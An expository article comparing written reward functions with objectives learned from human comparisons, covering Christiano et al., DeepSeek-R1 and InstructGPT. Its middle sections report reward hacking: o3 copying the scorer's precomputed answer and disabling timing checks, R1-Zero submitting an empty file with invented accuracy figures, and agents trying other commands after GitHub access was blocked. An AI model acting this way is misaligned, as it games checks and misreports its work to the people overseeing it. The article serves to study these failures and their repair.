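# Training agents on human preferences instead of a fixed objective

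## Objectives written by a designer and objectives learned from people

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer program to make a series of decisions. The program is the agent, and whatever it acts on is its environment: a video game, say, or the simulated body of a robot and the floor under it. At each step the agent receives an observation and sends back an action. Its policy is the rule by which it picks the action from what it has observed. Each step also yields a number, the reward, and training alters the policy little by little so that the rewards add up to more. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, writes the aim as finding the policy π with the largest value of

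V(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_T, a_T) ]

Here s is the situation at each step, a is the action the policy picks, R is the reward function, which assigns a number to each pair of s and a, and E is the average over all possible random outcomes. The objective is the total reward, so a chess program may give up its queen if that wins the game twenty moves later. Many versions use a discount factor to give later rewards less weight.

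Deep reinforcement learning uses deep neural networks, which are functions with many layers of adjustable numbers. An agent playing noughts and crosses could rely on a table of the best action for every position. But an agent that works from the image on a game screen, or from the angles and speeds of a robot's joints, hardly ever meets the same situation twice. A network lets it apply what it learned in similar situations.

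In an arcade game, the score can serve as the reward function R. For most other tasks, someone has to supply the function. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensors, and a simple approximation often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what anybody wanted. A designer can nonetheless write the function down before training starts, and it is then called a written objective. The alternative is to infer the function from what people say they prefer.

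### Preferences as numbers

Both routes assume that a single number can represent what people want. In decision theory, a utility function assigns a number to each outcome so that, of any two options, the person prefers the one with the higher expected utility, which is the average of the outcomes' numbers weighted by their probabilities. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that such a function exists exactly when a person's preferences meet four conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out.

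Completeness requires a person to judge, for every pair of options, either that one is better or that the two are equally good. Being just as happy with an apple as with a banana meets this condition, but having no view on how justice compares with mercy does not.

Transitivity requires that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. This rules out circular preferences. A stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a few cents for each swap around the circle, and will end up with her original stamp and less money.

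Under the continuity axiom, for any best, middling and worst outcome, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as getting the middling one for certain. The probabilities in that gamble determine the middling outcome's utility relative to the other two. Suppose a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a gamble with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff has a utility of 1, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, so one person's utilities cannot simply be added to another's.

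The last condition, independence, concerns gambles that share a part. If you prefer an apple to a banana, you should also prefer a coin that pays an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to the same coin with a banana on heads. People regularly break this condition, though it sounds harmless. The economist Maurice Allais found the best-known case in the 1950s. Many people choose $2,400 for certain over a draw from 100 tickets, of which 33 pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. If the $2,400 on those 66 tickets is removed from both options, the choice is between 34 tickets in 100 that pay $2,400 and 33 in 100 that pay $2,500, and many of the same people switch to the larger prize. The switch violates independence because the removed part was common to both options, and no utility function fits both choices.

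A reward function requires more than a utility function does, because it must split the value of a whole course of events into a sum over steps. Richard Sutton, a founder of the field, claimed that this is always possible. His reward hypothesis holds that all goals amount to maximising the expected sum of a received number. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) sets out the conditions under which this is true. Given a utility u over whole histories, one can always define the reward for a step as the rise in u that the step brings, but computing it may require a memory of everything that went before. For the reward to depend only on the latest observation and action, preferences must meet a fifth condition. Suppose a fair coin decides between a good course of events and a bad one. In the simplest case, without discounting, the condition requires that adding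 an extra step before the good course be exactly as acceptable as adding it before the bad one, so delay as such cannot matter. With discounting, delay may matter, but only by a fixed factor for each kind of step.

If a person's preferences violate these conditions, no reward function reproduces those preferences exactly, whether a designer writes it or a network learns it. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that encoding a goal as a reward assumes that everything in the goal is comparable, and recommends openness to other ways of describing goals.

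### Stated, revealed and considered preferences

"What people prefer" can mean at least three things. A stated preference is a person's recorded judgement that one behaviour or answer is better than another. A revealed preference is what an observer infers from the person's choices. A considered preference is what the person would prefer after careful thought, in a calm mood, with all the relevant information and no errors of reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) takes this last definition from the philosopher Richard Arneson and adds that anyone's considered preferences are hard to work out.

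What a person says she wants, what her choices show she wants, and what she would want if she knew more can all differ, and an agent could serve any one of these and fail the other two. For example, a woman booking a flight says she wants the cheapest ticket, but her past bookings show that she pays extra to avoid a nine-hour layover. If she knew that the airline was about to drop the route, she would want neither flight.

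According to the usual explanation, summarised in *Alignment Revisited* (2025), people's statements differ from their choices because statements lean towards ideals and what is socially acceptable, while choices show trade-offs under the constraints of the moment. People are also not very good at describing what they want. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, asked 267 people in the United States to choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then to write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. Given only a person's choices, the language model Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 74% of that person's later choices; given only the instructions, it predicted 71%. Two past choices were enough to match the accuracy of the instructions. When an AI wrote the instructions instead, accuracy rose to about the level of the full choice data, so the information could be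 put into words, but people had trouble doing so. Instructions fell furthest behind choices among people whose choices showed more of the Allais pattern.

Three percentage points is a small difference, a quarter of the participants did better with their instructions, and lotteries are only a small part of the decisions people make. Ellis and Huang also use "stated preference" for written instructions, which are closer to a written objective than to a judgement between two items. The judgements used in preference training fall between written instructions and real choices. The evaluator (the person who gives them) picks an option but does not have to live with it, so the judgement is a report of which item looks better. People also may not have a considered preference before they are asked. According to *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), people who meet a new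 situation often form their preferences while reflecting on it.

### One backflip, two objectives

*Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post by the AI company OpenAI on joint work with the laboratory DeepMind, compares both kinds of objective on the same task. The task was to teach a backflip to the Hopper, a simulated robot with a torso and a single jointed leg. Anyone can recognise a backflip, but it is harder to define one in terms of the quantities that a simulator reports.

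The team spent two hours writing a reward function by hand. With its variables put into words, the code reads:

reward = backward rotation × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × joint effort + 0.05 × backward slide)

The Farama Foundation's Hopper documentation makes it possible to decode the terms. Backward rotation is the torso's angular velocity with the sign reversed. Height is the torso's height in metres, and backward slide is its horizontal velocity, also with the sign reversed. Joint effort multiplies the action at each joint by that joint's angular velocity. Since the Hopper's actions are torques, the product is mechanical power, so the term rewards vigorous movement.

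The formula multiplies everything else by the speed of rotation, so a robot that stands still or leaps without turning scores zero. Speed of rotation summed over time gives the angle turned, so the total score measures roughly how far the robot has turned backwards, with more credit for turning high above the floor. The formula has no term for finishing a turn, landing upright or the shape of the body in the air. A clean landing raises the score only if it helps the robot start the next flip. The robot learned to flip, though OpenAI calls the result "a lot less elegant" than the flip learned from human feedback.

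For the learned version, an evaluator watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. A network fitted to these judgements supplied the reward. The evaluator made about 900 comparisons in less than an hour, while the simulated robot gathered about 70 hours of experience. Christiano and colleagues report that the robot learned to flip, land upright and start again, though nobody had written any code about landing.

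The learned objective also has omissions. It cannot directly include anything that a short clip doesn't show, such as the load on the motors, or anything that the evaluator failed to notice. It also lacks the evaluator's reasons, since each comparison records only which clip won. If an evaluator could not compare two clips, the system dropped the pair, so the data did not show this gap in the person's preferences, and the network scored such clips anyway. A reader can learn why the hand-written function rewards a movement from one line of code, but cannot learn why the network does so by inspecting its numbers.

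This example is weak evidence that learned objectives are better. It covers only one task, the researchers themselves were the evaluators, and the judgement about elegance is OpenAI's own opinion of two animations. It does show that a person who can only recognise a behaviour can teach it to an agent with little effort.

### Who fixes the function, and what can go wrong

An agent trained on human preferences maximises a reward function, just as an agent with a hand-written objective does. Christiano and colleagues fit a reward function to people's judgements and then train the policy to maximise it, much as they would with any other reward. People could not reward the agent directly, because it needs a reward at every step of a very long training run. In these experiments they gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with the environment, and a network fitted to their judgements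 supplies the rewards for the rest. The policy will exploit a flaw in this network as readily as a flaw in a hand-written formula.

A designer writes an objective before training, based on an understanding of the task and the simulator. Evaluators shape a learned objective, in this case during training, by judging behaviour the agent has produced. Christiano and colleagues also trained an agent on Enduro, a racing game whose score rewards overtaking. The evaluators preferred clips in which the car kept level with the others, and the agent learned to keep level for much of the time. With a learned objective, a designer still words the task, picks the evaluators and decides what they see.

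A policy can earn a high learned reward and still produce a bad result. One reason is that the reward model, the network that predicts the evaluators' judgements, can predict them wrongly. It is trained on a limited set of comparisons and has to extrapolate to everything else, and training pushes the policy towards whatever the network scores highly, including what it scores highly by mistake. When Christiano and colleagues gathered comparisons only at the start of training, their agent for the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played endless volleys.

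The other gap lies between the judgements and what is good for people. Evaluators can misread what they see. OpenAI mentions a robot hand that seemed to grasp an object but had only moved between the object and the camera. Evaluators can also want something that will harm them, even when they see it accurately. Philosophers who equate welfare with the satisfaction of preferences have long struggled with misinformed and self-defeating ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they usually respond by counting only filtered or refined preferences. That leads back to considered preferences, which nobody knows how to measure, and it can be criticised as paternalistic if someone else does the filtering.

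More comparisons or a better network can help the model predict people's judgements more accurately without making those judgements a better guide to people's welfare. A model that predicted every judgement perfectly would still have rewarded the agent for placing its hand in front of the camera, because the people judging it took that for success.

Researchers take four broad positions on what to train an agent to pursue. The first is that designers should write down the objective, at least where they can define success and check for it. The second is that the objective should come from human comparisons, because people recognise good behaviour more easily than they can define it. The third treats human judgements as evidence about a goal the agent does not know. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, for example, a human and a robot play a game in which both aim to maximise the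 human's reward function. The fourth rejects preferences as the target altogether. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form their preferences partly through dealing with AI systems, so a system could satisfy every expressed preference by shaping what people want.

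## The case for writing the objective down

A written objective exists before the agent does, so people can read it, run it on examples and argue about it while a mistake still costs only an edit. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, has a reward short enough to show this. When the task is to speed up a software library, the agent earns

reward = c × v

Here c is 1 if the library still produces correct outputs and 0 if it doesn't, and v is 1 if the speed-up beats that of a reference solution and 0 if it doesn't. Fast code that gives wrong answers therefore earns nothing. The speed-up is a geometric mean across several functions, and a function that has become slower counts as unchanged. A careful reader can see from this rule, without training an agent, that an agent could slow one function badly while speeding up the others, without the slowdown lowering its score.

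A mechanical test also gives the same result whatever the agent writes alongside its code. An agent that faces only such a test has no evaluator to please, so it gains nothing from a confident tone or a favorable camera angle.

A written objective can also penalize or reward things that no observer sees. The standard simulated-robot tasks subtract a penalty for large torques, the turning forces that motors apply at the joints. On a physical robot, large torques use energy and wear out parts. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty from their versions of the tasks. They reasoned that a person watching a clip cannot see torque, so the penalty did not represent people's preferences between clips. They instructed evaluators to judge only events they had witnessed.

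This affects how to read one of their main results, that agents trained with 700 human comparisons per task did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. That true reward no longer contained the part that evaluators could not see. An experimenter could display the torque beside each clip, but someone would first have to decide that torque matters and how much is too much, which is most of the work of writing a penalty.

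### Rewards from measured consequences

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) object to what they call human prejudgement, in which an expert judges an agent's proposed action before anyone knows what it leads to. An agent trained this way cannot discover a strategy that its evaluators fail to appreciate, so their understanding limits its performance. They argue that an agent can exceed this limit only if its reward comes from the environment. For example, a health assistant could learn from its user's resting heart rate and hours of sleep, and an agent searching for a stronger material could learn from measurements of tensile strength.

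If an agent had been trained on the reasoning and expert answers of 5,000 years ago, it might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits. If it had been trained on those of 300 years ago, it would have used Newton's mechanics. People got beyond each way of thinking by making predictions and checking them against the world, but an agent that learns only from expert approval can't check its answers this way.

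Silver and Sutton's best evidence comes from mathematics. AlphaProof, a DeepMind program, started from about a hundred thousand human-written formal proofs. It then generated a hundred million more by trial and error with a proof checker, and became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In mathematics, however, a fixed rule determines whether a proof is valid. Silver and Sutton say that earlier agents of this kind never moved from closed problems to open-ended ones with ill-defined rewards.

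The objection to prejudgement is strongest when people judge an action well before its consequences appear. It applies to a doctor who approves a diet plan before seeing its effect on the patient, but less to an evaluator who watches a backflip, because the backflip is the result she asked for. Silver and Sutton would still use some human feedback. They accept a person's report that a cake was tasty as a grounded reward, since it measures a result. Their list of possible signals also includes profit, exam results and "likes". Likes count people's approvals, so an agent that maximises them still has to please people.

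Someone also has to choose the signals. Silver and Sutton suggest a neural network that combines signals to suit the user's goal, such as getting fitter, and is adjusted over time using the user's reported satisfaction. Their proposal is therefore a hybrid, in which measured signals train the agent but satisfaction determines which signals count. They say trial and error could often correct mistakes in the reward, with "no guarantee of perfect alignment". Some consequences also arrive slowly, so an agent that learned only from drug trials would learn very little in a year.

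### What DeepSeek checked

A verifiable reward is computed by a mechanical check, such as a unit test (a small program that tests a piece of code) or a proof checker. The Chinese company DeepSeek showed how much a language model can learn from such rewards. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models. For the first, R1-Zero, DeepSeek started with a model that had only learned to predict text and trained it using only mechanical checks. For a maths problem, the model had to put its final answer in a box, and a program compared it with the known answer. For a programming problem, a compiler ran the model's code against prepared test cases. The model also earned a format reward, weighted equally, for putting its reasoning between set markers, but no part of the reward depended on how it reasoned.

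The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and the training algorithm scored each one against the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Each right answer then has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are right, or all 16 wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. So the method needs a reliable check and problems that the model can already solve some of the time.

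During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average for human competitors. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning because it had observed that policies exploit them during large-scale training. Retraining a reward model would also have taken more computing power and complicated the process.

R1-Zero's chains of reasoning were hard to read, though, and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. Its reward had no term for readability. For the second model, R1, DeepSeek added a term for the proportion of words in the reasoning that belonged to the target language. This made the reasoning easier to read but the model slightly less accurate. DeepSeek could state this tradeoff openly because it had written both terms down.

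For helpfulness and safety, DeepSeek went back to learned reward models. It trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of answers. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, compared each pair four times with the order shuffled. The safety model was trained on answers to 106,000 prompts, with each answer labeled safe or unsafe. DeepSeek used these preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because it found that longer use could lead the policy to exploit them.

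That final stage raised R1's score on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 62.1 to 87.6 and on ArenaHard from 75.6 to 92.3, while its AIME accuracy barely changed. AlpacaEval and ArenaHard measure how often a judge prefers the model's answer to another. The gains show that judges liked R1's answers more, but not whether the answers had become more useful.

### Meeting the letter of the objective

An agent can maximise a written objective without doing what the person who wrote it wanted. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an example from a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. Most people who play it try to finish quickly and ahead of the others, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race, and trained an agent to maximise it. The agent found a lagoon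 where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets, timing each pass to hit them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

*Specification Gaming* (DeepMind, 2020) attributes the boat's circling to reward shaping, which means giving an agent some reward on the way to a goal. Shaping can change which policy is best unless it is "potential-based", which means, roughly, that the reward for each step equals the change in some measure of progress. A boat that gained points for moving forward along the track and lost as many for moving back would net zero points from each circle, whereas targets that keep reappearing give it points every time around.

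More careful wording cannot rule out such cases completely. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* proves a result about pairs of reward functions, which can be read as a written one and one that captures what the designer really wants. If the two rank some policies differently, and the agent may adopt any policy, including those that choose actions at random, then some change of policy raises the written reward and lowers the real one. The only exception is when one of the functions gives every policy the same score. The result also holds for learned rewards, so it doesn't favour either approach. It shows only that a harmful change exists, and training may never find it.

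With coding agents, training evidently does find such changes. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested several models, chiefly OpenAI's o3, and reported the results in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one task, o3 had to write a fast program to run on a graphics chip, and a scorer compared the program's output with a known correct answer. o3's program searched the running scorer for the answer the scorer had already worked out, and returned that instead of computing anything. It also disabled the synchronisation that the scorer needed to measure the program's running time.

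METR found such exploits in 0.7% of o3's runs on one large set of tasks. They were more than 43 times as common on another set, RE-Bench, and occurred in every run of one task there. METR suggests that this may be because the model could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, though those tasks were also harder. If METR is right, writing an objective down so that designers can inspect it also makes it easier for an agent to get around, if the agent can read it too.

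Unlike the boat-racing agent, which had no concept of a race, o3 could answer questions about what its user intended. When METR asked whether its plan for the graphics-chip task followed the user's intention, it answered "no" ten times out of ten. Better instructions barely helped. METR's figures for one task, reproduced in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), show that o3 planned an exploit in 80% of runs with the original prompt, 80% when the prompt asked it not to cheat, and 95% when it asked for methods the designer had probably intended. With only 20 runs per prompt, the differences mean little, but the rate was high with all three prompts. o3 received no reward for its scores in these tests, and METR takes the behaviour as evidence of what had earned reward in training.

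Later models still have this problem. Rogero, who writes for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns of catastrophe from advanced AI, collects reports from 2026. In one, METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 attempted exploits in about 80% of its tries at tasks from an early version of a coding benchmark. In another, the software company Cursor used a model to audit 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on a different benchmark, and the audit classified 63% of the successful solutions as having retrieved a known fix. The reports conflict on whether more capable models exploit tests more often.

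*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on realistic multi-step tasks that could be solved honestly but also contained shortcuts. R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained only on mechanical checks, had the highest exploit rate, at 13.9%. In one run it had to train a classifier and report its accuracy. It read the checking script, worked out that the script never opened the classifier file, and submitted an empty file with invented figures. DeepSeek-V3, which started from the same base model but learned mainly from example answers, exploited 0.6% of tasks. The two models' later training differed in several ways, so the gap can't be attributed to the reward alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 exploited no tasks, though models of its kind typically go through reinforcement learning too.

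### Repairing the check

Defenders of written objectives reply that a designer who finds an exploit can close it. When Thaman made the test environments harder to exploit, the rate of exploits fell by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 87.7%, and the models solved as many tasks as before. In one task, o3 had copied its answers from one of the grader's files. Once Thaman removed the agent's access to the folder containing that file, o3 solved the task without cheating. *Multi-step SWE* uses a similar defence. It runs its tests in a separate container on a copy of the agent's work, so the agent can't rewrite the scorer.

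An advantage of a written objective is that people can correct a faulty line in it, whereas a learned reward has no such line to correct. METR recommends repairing the scorer rather than punishing the model, because penalizing the exploits a monitor catches encourages those it misses. Undetected exploits could be harmful, since in some experiments models that learned to exploit rewards went on to misbehave in other ways.

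However, repairs have to continue as the agent improves. Models that almost never exploited Thaman's standard tasks exploited harder versions more often. When the Qwen Team, Alibaba's language-model group, blocked some commands for fetching material from the code-sharing site GitHub, its agents tried other commands. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the same team, reports that targeted checks suppress exploits and improve the work, but concludes that no fixed reward function stays effective as the policy gets better.

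Somebody also has to notice the exploit. METR searched one batch of runs in two ways, by inspecting suspiciously high scores and by having a language model read the transcripts. Both methods caught the same two exploits, but two more were found only by the language model and another only by inspecting scores. METR's staff sometimes found it hard to say what counted as cheating, since they had to judge what the task's author meant. A repaired check therefore also contains human judgement, which a designer has turned into code. Some researchers would have the agent itself infer the intended goal from the flawed one.

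### Tasks without a check

Even in software, code can pass the tests without giving users what they want. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) cites studies in which tests passed bad code and failed good code, and another that found a gap between test-based rewards and what users intended. The Qwen Team relies on tests for general coding tasks, a rubric for the visible parts of websites, and the users themselves for agents doing real-world jobs. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific work, finds that checking what an agent did is often a bigger obstacle than the agent's limited ability.

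Some tasks have no check to repair. DeepSeek says it is hard to build a dependable reward for writing. A program can count the words in a condolence letter and check the spelling, but how good the letter is depends on how the bereaved person takes it. Advice is similarly hard to check when its results take years to appear, or when nobody can tell what would have happened without it.

A defender of written objectives therefore has to show that a check still separates good work from bad after a policy has trained against it for a long time, and that designers can find exploits as fast as training does. The defender must also show, for tasks such as letters and advice, that some measurable result can stand in for quality or that skill on checkable tasks carries over. DeepSeek's figures give little evidence that it does. The first stage of reinforcement learning for R1, which focused on reasoning,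 raised its AIME accuracy from 59.0% to 74.0%, while its ArenaHard score fell from 77.0 to 73.2. A defender could answer that ArenaHard only measures what a judge likes, but would then need some other measure of a good answer.

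## The case for learning the objective from human comparisons

The case for learning an objective from human comparisons rests on the fact that judging a result often takes less skill than defining or producing a good one. For example, a bereaved reader can usually tell which of two condolence letters is better, even if she couldn't write a good letter herself or state a rule for what makes one good.

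People can also teach a program without a formula by demonstrating the task. The program can copy the demonstration or infer a reward function that would explain it (inverse reinforcement learning). Christiano and colleagues point out that neither method applies directly to behaviour that people find hard to demonstrate, such as controlling a robot with many joints and a non-human body. They wanted a method that non-experts could use without spending much time, and that required people only to recognise the behaviour they wanted.

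"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" used comparisons instead of scores because people gave more consistent answers that way. An evaluator who gives a clip seven out of ten in the morning may mean something different by seven after watching better clips all afternoon. She doesn't have to remember a scale to say which of two clips is better.

### How the 2017 algorithm works

The algorithm maintains a policy and a reward model, both neural networks, and runs three processes at once. In the first, the policy acts in the environment, and an ordinary reinforcement learning method adjusts it to increase the total reward predicted by the reward model. The second process sends pairs of one- to two-second clips of the policy's behaviour to a person, who picks the better clip, calls a tie or answers "can't tell". The third adjusts the reward model to fit all the comparisons collected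 so far.

These processes run at the same time, so the policy trains on a reward function that keeps changing. Christiano and colleagues chose learning methods that work despite these changes.

They also tried not to waste the evaluator's time on uninformative pairs. They trained three reward models on different random samples of the comparisons, generated ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, and showed people the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. On the robot tasks, they collected a quarter of the comparisons at the start, using behavior from an untrained policy, and the rest at a decreasing rate.

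### From choices to rewards

The reward model gives a number to each step, but a person only picks a clip. The Bradley-Terry model connects the two by assuming that the chance of preferring one item to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Here a clip's score is the sum of its predicted rewards. If clips A and B have scores R_A and R_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

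Suppose the predicted rewards add up to 2 for clip A and 1 for clip B. The formula then gives a probability of e² / (e² + e¹), or about 73%, that a person will choose A. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. Reward totals of 102 and 101 would also give 73%, so comparisons don't determine the reward's zero point.

Training the reward model means making the people's actual choices as probable as possible. The quantity to reduce is the cross-entropy loss:

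loss = − Σ [ μ_A log P(A preferred to B) + μ_B log P(B preferred to A) ]

The sum runs over all the pairs. If the person chose A, μ_A is 1 and μ_B is 0. If the person called a tie, both μ values are 0.5, which pushes the two scores together. In the example, choosing A adds 0.31 to the loss and choosing B adds 1.31, so a surprising choice changes the network more than an expected one.

Christiano and colleagues changed the formula to allow for careless answers. They assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which turns 0.73 into 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.05, or about 0.71. The original formula implies that people almost never make a mistake when one clip is far better, but anyone can press the wrong key. Under that formula, a mistake on a pair whose scores differ by 10 would add about 10 to the loss and could distort the whole reward function. The change limits the amount any single answer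 can add to about 3.

The formula also assumes that evaluators don't care when something happens within a clip. Because it gives every clip one number, it cannot represent circular preferences. It measures how strongly people prefer a clip by how consistently they choose it. A single choice shows only which clip the evaluator prefers, so estimating how much they prefer it takes many overlapping comparisons.

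### Robots and Atari games

Christiano and colleagues tested whether comparisons could replace a written reward by hiding the reward from the agent in tasks that already had one. They used eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. They blanked out the score on the Atari screen. They also removed early endings from the robot tasks, because ending an episode when the robot falls would reveal that falling is bad.

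For each task, they compared agents trained on the true reward, on human comparisons, and on synthetic comparisons, in which a program always chose the clip with the higher true reward. They then measured all the agents by the true reward, which didn't depend on anyone's approval.

On the robot tasks, training on a reward learned from 700 human comparisons nearly matched training on the true reward, but was less stable. A human comparison was from half as useful to just as useful as a synthetic one, depending on the task. The Atari games were harder, and results varied widely with 5,500 human comparisons per game.

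| Game | Result compared with training on the true score |
|---|---|
| BeamRider, Pong | 3,300 synthetic comparisons matched it or came close |
| Seaquest | Synthetic comparisons came near it, but more slowly |
| Q*bert | Synthetic comparisons came near it slowly; with human comparisons the agent never beat the first level |
| Space Invaders, Breakout | Synthetic comparisons never matched it, though the agents improved a lot |
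| Enduro | Human comparisons beat it |

On most of the games, human comparisons worked about as well as the same number of synthetic ones, or slightly worse. Christiano and colleagues suggest that training failed on Q*bert because short clips of the game are confusing.

An agent can do better with a learned reward than with the true one because the learned reward may give credit earlier. In Enduro, an agent that acts at random rarely overtakes another car, so it learns little from the score, but the evaluators favoured any progress towards overtaking. On the robot task Ant, contractors had instructions to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and their comparisons helped more than the hand-written reward's bonus for staying upright. With 1,400 comparisons, even synthetic ones gave slightly better results than the true reward on the robot tasks. Reward shaping also sent OpenAI's racing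 boat in circles, but here the shaping came from judgements of behaviour and improved performance.

Each human-feedback result comes from a single training run, while the other curves average five runs on the robot tasks and three on the games. Reinforcement learning results can vary a lot between runs, so the success on Enduro and the failure on Q*bert may both be partly due to luck. One of the researchers gave the feedback on two of the robot tasks.

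The contractors' instructions are another reason for caution. For the Hopper, the instructions were to prefer the clip in which the robot's centre moved further to the right, and to break ties by height. For the games, the instructions listed what was good and bad, and contractors were asked to play for five minutes first. These instructions are objectives written in plain English. The benchmark experiments therefore show that a few sentences and several hundred judgements can replace a formula, but not that people can teach an agent something nobody has specified.

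The backflip is better evidence for that, and so is a second new behaviour. A two-legged robot called Half-Cheetah learned from 800 comparisons to move forward on one leg. But neither task had a true reward to measure the result against.

The method was cheap. Christiano and colleagues estimated that training an Atari agent cost about $25 in computing and that 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage.

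### Why the comparisons have to continue

Christiano and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time to see which ones mattered. They used synthetic comparisons for these tests, so human error can't explain the results. Performance suffered particularly when they collected all the comparisons at the start of training. In this test, the Pong agent sometimes learned to play endless rallies, even though the synthetic judge made no mistakes and preferred winning points to merely keeping the ball in play.

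The problem came from which clips the judge saw. A policy that acts almost at random presumably misses the ball often and seldom wins a point. A reward model fitted to such clips can learn that missing is bad without learning much about winning. As the policy improves, it reaches situations that the early comparisons didn't cover, and it maximises the part of the goal that the reward model has captured. It can do this by returning every ball forever, without winning a point.

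If comparisons continue, an evaluator will eventually see a clip of an endless rally beside a clip of a winning shot. The evaluator picks the winning shot, and that choice changes the reward model. Fixing a written objective requires a designer to notice an exploit, work out its cause and rewrite the check, whereas an evaluator only has to prefer the other clip and doesn't have to describe the fault. This advantage of learned objectives depends on the evaluator seeing that something is wrong.

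In other tests, choosing the pairs on which the reward models disagreed made performance worse on some tasks. Comparisons worked much better than scores on the robot tasks, where the size of the rewards varied widely, but neither was consistently better on the games. The reward model learned more per judgement from clips than from single frames. People needed a moment to understand what they were looking at, so very short clips saved them little time.

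### From clips to answers

Two years later, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI, 2019) applied the method to language models, using text in place of clips. A person read a prompt and chose the best of four continuations. From these choices, the reward model learned to score a whole continuation, even though a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

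For tasks of style, such as continuing a story in a positive tone, 5,000 comparisons were enough for people to prefer the trained model's text to the original model's at least 86% of the time. The summarization models trained on 60,000 comparisons and learned to copy whole sentences from the source. Copying is an easy way to be accurate, and some evaluators checked for it as a quick test of accuracy. Continuing to collect comparisons during training made no difference on the style tasks, but for summaries of Reddit posts, people preferred the resulting model 71% of the time to one trained only on early comparisons.

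The usual alternative was to train a model to imitate human-written summaries. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) argues that imitation doesn't distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from unimportant ones, such as the choice between synonyms. It also teaches the model to reproduce bad examples along with good ones.

The researchers collected about 65,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. After each large batch, they retrained the models on all the comparisons collected so far. They also trained the evaluators until they agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. People preferred the summaries of a comparison-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an imitation-trained model about ten times larger.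 The models trained on comparisons wrote longer summaries, which accounted for part of the gain, but after a correction for length, people still preferred the largest model's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time.

Stiennon and colleagues also compared the learned reward with ROUGE, a standard formula that scores a summary by how many words and phrases it shares with a reference summary. People judged that maximising the learned reward produced better summaries than maximising ROUGE. This test favoured the learned reward, which had been fitted to human judgements. Still, human judgement is a reasonable test for a summary, and researchers had been using ROUGE as a reward.

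In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended the method from one task to almost anything a user might ask of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model. They hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers for GPT-3 to imitate. The contractors then ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each of 33,000 prompts. Ranking nine answers is efficient because it yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The team fitted a reward model to these comparisons and trained the policy, InstructGPT, to maximise the reward model's score.

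Contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time. People who had provided none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

Ouyang and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0, which favour tasks that automatic metrics can score easily, such as classification. People preferred InstructGPT's answers to the FLAN model's 78% of the time and to the T0 model's 79% of the time. The team attributes this to the mix of customer requests, of which only about 18% were classification and factual questions, while about 57% were open-ended writing and brainstorming. Those customers were early users of one company's product, but their requests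 show how much work an automatic check would have missed.

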